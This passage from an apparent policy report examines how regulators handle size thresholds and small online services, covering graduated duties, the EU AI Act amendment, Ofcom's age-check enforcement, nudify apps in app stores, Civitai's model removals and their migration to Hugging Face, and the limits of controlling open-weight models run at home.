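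Duties that increase gradually with size mainly address the problem of firms staying small to avoid a threshold. In the earlier hypothetical case, a platform with 44.9 million EU users turned down 300,000 more because crossing the threshold would bring in €2 million a year and cost €5 million. If the cost instead rose evenly from nothing at 30 million users to €5 million at 60 million, the extra 300,000 users would add only €50,000, and the platform would grow.

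The change also has drawbacks. A platform with 44.9 million users would pay about €2.5 million instead of nothing. A platform with 50 million would pay €3.3 million instead of €5 million, and would presumably do less. Some duties are also hard to divide, since a company either has an independent audit or doesn't, although the law could require one every three years at first and every year later.

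The EU took a small step in this direction in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Recital 6 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that companies that outgrow the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise suddenly face rules written for large ones. The Act now extends several concessions to "small mid-caps", companies with up to about 750 staff. They can provide their technical documentation on a simplified form, which assessors must accept, and can match their quality controls to their size.

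The amendment reduces paperwork without lowering the required level of protection, so it should add little risk below the threshold. But it mostly moves the threshold from 250 employees to 750, and a company could still report 749 to stay below it, as French manufacturers reported 49.

A scale that depends only on size also gives the lightest duties to the smallest services, including the dangerous ones. The terrorist-content regulation handles this better, because a host's size affects how heavy its duties are but not whether it has them.

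### One small model under each design

Suppose a company with 40 staff and €4 million in revenue releases an open-weight language model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the Commission's formula, the training took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model hacks about as well as the best closed models did nine months earlier, and few people outside the field have heard of the company. Current EU law requires the company to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, while the American state laws on frontier models impose no requirements on it.

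| Design | Would it catch the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | Perhaps, after release | Somebody has to notice the model, and it trails the most advanced ones |
| Duties tied to features | No | The existing rules concern children and intimate images, not hacking |
| Line within a factor of ten of the largest model | No | The line would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Line that falls as methods improve | Yes | It would be about 4.6 × 10^22, and would catch hundreds of others |
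| Line set by a hacking test | Yes, before release | Only if the law makes small developers take the test |
| Company rule | No | Revenue is far below any likely limit |
| Gradual duties | Lightly | The model would face only the duties at the bottom of the scale |

The presumption about reach wouldn't help designate an open-weight model, because it counts registered business users, and people who download open weights don't register. An alert for concrete risk would be the better route. The Commission could download the weights and test the model without the developer's cooperation, but by then attackers could download them too.

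If Google had distilled the same model from one of its own, a company-wide rule would cover it, and the hacking test would give the same result as before. If the model also edited photographs and readily produced realistic nudes of real people, the EU's new ban would apply to it but would not address the hacking.

The most promising arrangement for this case combines three of the designs. Models above a compute line set well below 10^25 would face only a short, standard test supplied by a public body, and a bad result would trigger the heavier duties. Bommasani and colleagues and Ansari both favour using compute as a first screen of this sort. The 40-person company would lose perhaps a few days, and developers of harmless models would have no further duties after passing.

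This would still miss models trained below the lower threshold, and models that become dangerous only when somebody connects them to better tools. It also relies on companies to come forward before they publish a model. A company that ignored the rule could post the weights from a country where the regulator has nobody to contact, and testing the model afterwards could only warn defenders about what attackers already had.

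## What can be done about thousands of services too small to supervise one by one?

Wherever legislators put a threshold, some markets have too many services for a regulator to inspect. When Ofcom studied British age checks, it worked from a list of about 21,000 adult websites. By July 2026, about 18 months after it began enforcing the checks, it had opened 23 investigations covering 88 services. At that pace it would need more than 350 years to investigate every site on the list, although not all of them need an age check.

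A regulator can get further by acting on the companies that small services depend on, sending investigators wherever users are moving, or giving small operators free tools. These approaches work the same way wherever the threshold is set.

### Search engines

Obscure sites depend on search engines for visitors. In Ofcom's study of children aged 8 to 14, 62% of those who opened a pornography site went there straight from a search engine at least once. Search accounted for about 30% of all their visits to such sites.

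In May 2026 Ofcom ran general pornography searches on Google without logging in. On the first page, 33% of results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked British visitors. In a similar test of Bing in June, 54% did. Ofcom warns against comparing the two figures, because the methods differed and both analyses were early.

Comparing searches on the same engine is safer. When Ofcom searched Google for pornography and ways around age checks, open sites made up only 15% of first-page results. But 78% of those searches still returned at least one open site, compared with 90% of general searches. On Bing, open sites also made up a smaller share of results than in general searches (39%), but 83% of searches returned at least one. A child needs only one, so a search engine could halve the open sites in its results and still protect few children. The share of searches that return no open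 site would be a better target.

British law requires search engines to minimise children's exposure to pornography but doesn't require them to check ages. Google and Bing apply stricter settings when they infer that a user is a child, but this doesn't help children who search without logging in. Both companies agreed to work on the problem, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026), but neither appears to have announced a solution since.

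Ranking sites without age checks lower in search results is worth trying because it would weaken the financial incentive to leave the checks out. A site that adds checks now loses visitors and the advertising income they bring. With the lower ranking, a site without checks would lose visitors too. Adults could still reach any site by typing in its address. The direct effect would be limited to the 30% of arrivals that come from search, though some children who reached a site by a link had probably started with a search.

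### App stores

Apple and Google decide which apps most phone users can install, and both ban apps that make sexualised images of people without their consent. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group within the non-profit Campaign for Accountability, found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could undress women in photographs or put them in minimal clothing. It listed them in *Broken Promises*. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the group and the broadcaster CNBC contacted it, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google's app stores continue to host dozens of 'nudify' apps* (2026).

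Tech Transparency Project looked again in April for *Dangerous by Design*, searching the app stores from new accounts with seven terms such as "nudify" and "face swap". It tested the apps it found on AI-generated photographs of women who don't exist. Eighteen of 46 Apple apps and 20 of 49 Google apps could undress the women. The stores' search suggestions led to more such apps. Apple then removed another 15 apps and Google seven, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*.

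The two rounds used different methods, so they can't show whether the number of apps fell. But they show that many were available three months after the first removals, and that removals followed enquiries from campaigners and journalists. The April figures may be too low, because the group tested only free features.

Searching for suspicious names would miss many apps that can make nude fakes of real people. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand and found that 109 could make such images, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. Another 16 blocked some attempts but not all. Developers market the apps as a way to make friends laugh, so a store has to test each one to know what it does. If a university team can test 155 apps, Apple and Google can test every face-editing app before accepting it.

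App stores have less control over websites, which people can open in a phone's browser, and they may be more lenient with powerful developers. In 2026, Apple threatened to remove Grok's app over sexualised deepfakes but never did.

### Card payments and Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share AI image models, including small add-on files that let a model draw a particular person. Many users made pornography with them. In spring 2025, under pressure from its card payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of sexual content and made models of real people harder to find. But from 23 May users could no longer buy the site's currency or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month Civitai banned models of real people altogether, citing the payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe, as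 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported.

University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic found that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used their data to show that Civitai's users organised on Discord, wrote software to copy models in batches, and put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". Other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art, which restricted depictions of celebrities that July under the same kind of pressure.

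About one deleted model in ten therefore reappeared on Hugging Face. The true migration share, m in the formula for the net cut in harm, is probably higher, because people are likely to have saved the most popular models and nobody can count the copies on private computers. But searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name will not find these files, so users have to know about a separate website that the archivists built. That should put off casual users more than committed ones, as happened when Kiwi Farms lost its service providers.

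Hugging Face could also use the archivists' website to find the copies. The site lists each model by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, so the company could compare the hashes of the deleted models with those of its own files. Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the copies. Its rules forbid sexual content created without explicit consent but don't mention models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasts this with the company's public statements against deepfake pornography.

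### The objection to private gatekeepers

The payment companies' pressure also affected lawful material. Civitai's first round of bans covered fictional incest and fetishes involving bodily fluids, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Most of the deleted models that reappeared on Hugging Face depicted female celebrities, but two depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. A payment company loses little by dropping a small customer and may fear for its reputation if it keeps one, so it has reason to demand more than the law requires.

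Sites that host models can be inconsistent too. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden* that Hugging Face took down models that imitated the Chinese president's voice but left up similar ones of the American president. A co-founder of Hugging Face justified one removal by saying that the rules of some underlying software barred political uses.

This objection is much weaker when the company applies a legal test that others can check. Anyone can see whether a pornography site asks for proof of age, so a search engine that ranks sites on that basis has little room for favouritism. Favouritism is much easier for a card company that decides in private which fantasies are acceptable.

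Courts offer more accountability but take longer. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million* (2025) warns that this may take a long time, during which children can use the site. For a site that refuses to check ages, the wait is probably worth it, since a court can hear the operator's side and limit the order to what the law requires.

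### Sending investigators where users go

Ofcom has responded to the migration of users that followed the age-check duty by giving enforcement priority to sites that are gaining users because they have no checks. When it sets a fine, it considers how much the provider earned by breaking the law. Of the 88 services it had investigated by July 2026, 73% had added checks or blocked British visitors. By then it had fined seven providers, responsible for 24 sites, a total of about £4.4 million.

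That is a good result for services that Ofcom chose because they seemed to be breaking the rules. Some would presumably have complied without an investigation, though, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

The number of top 100 pornography sites with age checks rose from 41 in August 2025 but has slipped since January 2026. Ofcom's investigations can succeed even as fewer leading sites have age checks, because each investigation deals with a fixed set of services and the top 100 keeps changing.

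Slow enforcement is a large part of the difficulty. Ofcom opened its investigation into Porntrex on 19 November 2025 and fined the provider £285,000 on 27 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. If a case takes a year, an open site can spend most of that time collecting advertising income from users who left its competitors. The fine has to exceed that income to make delay unprofitable.

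Investigators can move faster when they have a direct lead. Two file-sharing services that Ofcom was investigating over child abuse material began redirecting users to a third, Pixeldrain, which Ofcom then assessed as well, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*. But small services compete with prominent ones for staff time. Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok's age checks in July 2026 and another into Pornhub's in September.

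### Seeing a move early

A regulator that wants to follow users needs several kinds of data, because each has a different weakness:

| Data | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor estimates for each site | Which open sites are growing | Count one person several times |
| Browsing records from a panel of people | Whether people who left a site went elsewhere or stopped | Panels are small, especially of children |
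| Search trends | Interest in a new site, within days | Don't show whether anyone visited |
| Use of VPN apps | How many people hide their location | Don't show why |
| A list of each operator's sites | Where a company may send its users | Some operators don't answer |

For all of these, a regulator needs to start collecting data before a rule takes effect, so that it has a normal level to compare against. Ofcom grouped sites by their traffic from April to June 2025, before the duty began, because later figures already reflected the migration.

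It also needs a sensible way to flag growing sites for investigation. The sites with the largest percentage growth in Ofcom's data were tiny. Suppose one site grew by 365%, from 200 daily visitors to 930, while another grew by 150%, from 10,000 to 25,000. If sites were ranked by percentage growth, investigators would look at the first, which gained 730 visitors, before the second, which gained 15,000. Absolute growth is usually the better guide, unless the small site hosts something much worse.

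Search trends are quick and inexpensive enough to check that they can serve as a first warning. In a post on the social media server of the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, Baker (2026) pointed to a paper reporting that searches for some lesser-known sites with more extreme or less moderated content had risen since the Online Safety Act. Baker had warned in interviews that this would happen. A rise in searches doesn't show how many people watched anything, but a regulator can use it to decide which sites to look at.

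VPN figures are harder to use. Ofcom estimates that the number of people using VPN apps daily in Britain rose from 1.2 million before the duty to 2.2 million in its latest data, but it can't tell how much of the increase came from children. A rise in VPN use also makes visitor estimates less reliable.

Ownership data can be the hardest to get. Ofcom sent a formal request for information to the operator of XXBrits, which had 14 web addresses, and received no reply. It has also ordered the operator of motherless.com and another provider to list all their sites, with daily penalties if they still fail to comply (Antoniou, 2026, *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement*). These penalties work only if Ofcom can find the company and the company has something to lose in Britain.

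For terrorist material, Bradley argues that regulators should pay specialist groups for live data, since many of these groups already track links between extremist channels. He also wants regulators to warn each other before taking any step likely to drive users to other services. After Telegram announced a crackdown on illegal content in September 2024, some white supremacists moved to SimpleX, a private messaging app based in Britain. With notice, British authorities could have contacted SimpleX before they arrived.

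### Free tools for small operators

Many small services host illegal material because nobody there has the time or the software to find it. An October 2024 study that Bradley cites found that small hosting companies often hadn't heard of the EU's terrorist-content rules.

Shared hash databases save these companies the most work. The Internet Watch Foundation and similar groups calculate hashes for images that experts have confirmed as child abuse, and a service compares the hash of each upload with the list. Services normally use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes or compresses an image. The operator doesn't need to look at the images or employ anyone to classify them.

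Ofcom has combined this help with pressure. Two file-sharing services, 1Fichier and Gofile, adopted perceptual hash-matching after Ofcom investigated them, and Ofcom took no further action, according to Bristows' *Ofcom publishes update on 11 investigations under the Online Safety Act*. In November 2026, Ofcom extended the approach with new rules that require pornography sites to match uploads against known child abuse material and also call for detection of terrorist content, according to IBTimes UK's *Porn Sites Face Major Crackdown* (2026).

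The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism runs a separate database for terrorist material. The forum had 33 members when Bradley wrote, compared with more than 100,000 services within the scope of the British Act. Streamable joined only after the Buffalo attack video had spread on its platform.

Alerts reach more companies. Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit, sent 10,174 alerts to 57 companies between December 2021 and December 2022, and the companies removed 82% of the material. These figures come from the group's most recent report when Bradley wrote. If each alert concerned one item, about 1,800 items stayed online. The 82% covers only what the group found and reported, and some of the material might have come down anyway. Still, it suggests that many small companies will act once somebody shows them what to remove.

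Alerts put lawful speech at risk, because a host with two employees may delete whatever an expert group reports. EU removal orders have more checks but are much rarer. Member states sent only 239 through Europol's system in 2023. Groups that send alerts could reduce the risk by publishing their error rates and giving the person who posted the material a way to object.

Free software can help with the rest of the work. ROOST, a non-profit launched in February 2025 with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, gives away tools for handling reports and reviewing posts, but someone still has to do the reviewing. Hash databases recognise only images that somebody has already found, so they would miss a new deepfake however many services used them.

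None of this works on an operator who rejects the rules. BitChute tripled its moderation team after talks with Ofcom but still withdrew from Britain. The lawyer for the message board 4chan said it would not pay a £520,000 British fine, according to *Porn site fined £800,000 for not rolling out age checks*. Extremists or their supporters probably ran five of the services on ISD's list of the 20 that Islamic State and al-Qaeda channels linked to most. Offering those five moderation software would be pointless. The remaining option is to press the companies that register such services' web addresses or protect them from attack, but Kiwi Farms showed that a determined operator can replace those companies.

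### AI models on people's own computers

Most of these methods depend on a company that runs a service and can change it. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home, no such company is involved:

| Method | Website or online app | Model on the user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | Makes the site harder to find | Makes the download harder to find |
| App stores | Can remove the app | Can refuse phone apps that include the model |
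| Payment companies | Can cut off the site's income | Can press only the sites that distribute the model |
| Investigators who follow users | Can use traffic data | Have no traffic to follow after the download |
| Hash-matching | Finds known images when users upload them | Finds exact copies of a banned model on hosting sites |
| Alerts | Tell the operator what to remove | Tell the hosting site, but not the people with copies |

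The sites that distribute models are therefore the main point of control. Civitai's decision removed at least 50,000 models, but hundreds of people then began trying to restore them. Hash matching is also less reliable for model files than for pictures. An ordinary file hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all, so a banned model that a user retrains or compresses no longer matches a list of banned hashes. A host can test such a file, but that takes far more work than comparing hashes.

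How much harm can be prevented by making a tool harder to find depends on who is looking for it. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate may give up if the tool isn't in an app store or on the first page of a search. Making such tools harder to find could therefore prevent many of these images, even though the tools still exist. A criminal group that wants a model for hacking needs only one copy and will take the trouble to find it. Removing a general model from Hugging Face would also take it away from the researchers and companies who use it lawfully. For hacking, the useful time to intervene is therefore before the developer publishes the weights.

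Some controls could work on what a model produces, whichever computer it runs on. Britain plans to make Apple and Google block nude images on children's phones (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*). If the phone recognises a fake nude, it could block one made on a home computer as easily as one from a website. Child safety groups support the plan, but privacy experts object that it means scanning people's phones. The block also wouldn't stop an adult from making the image or showing it on another device.

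Spam filters, software updates and rules on publishing intimate images also work regardless of where the model ran, because they take effect when an email arrives, an attack begins or a picture goes online. They cannot help when someone makes a fake intimate image and shows it to others on a laptop without posting it.
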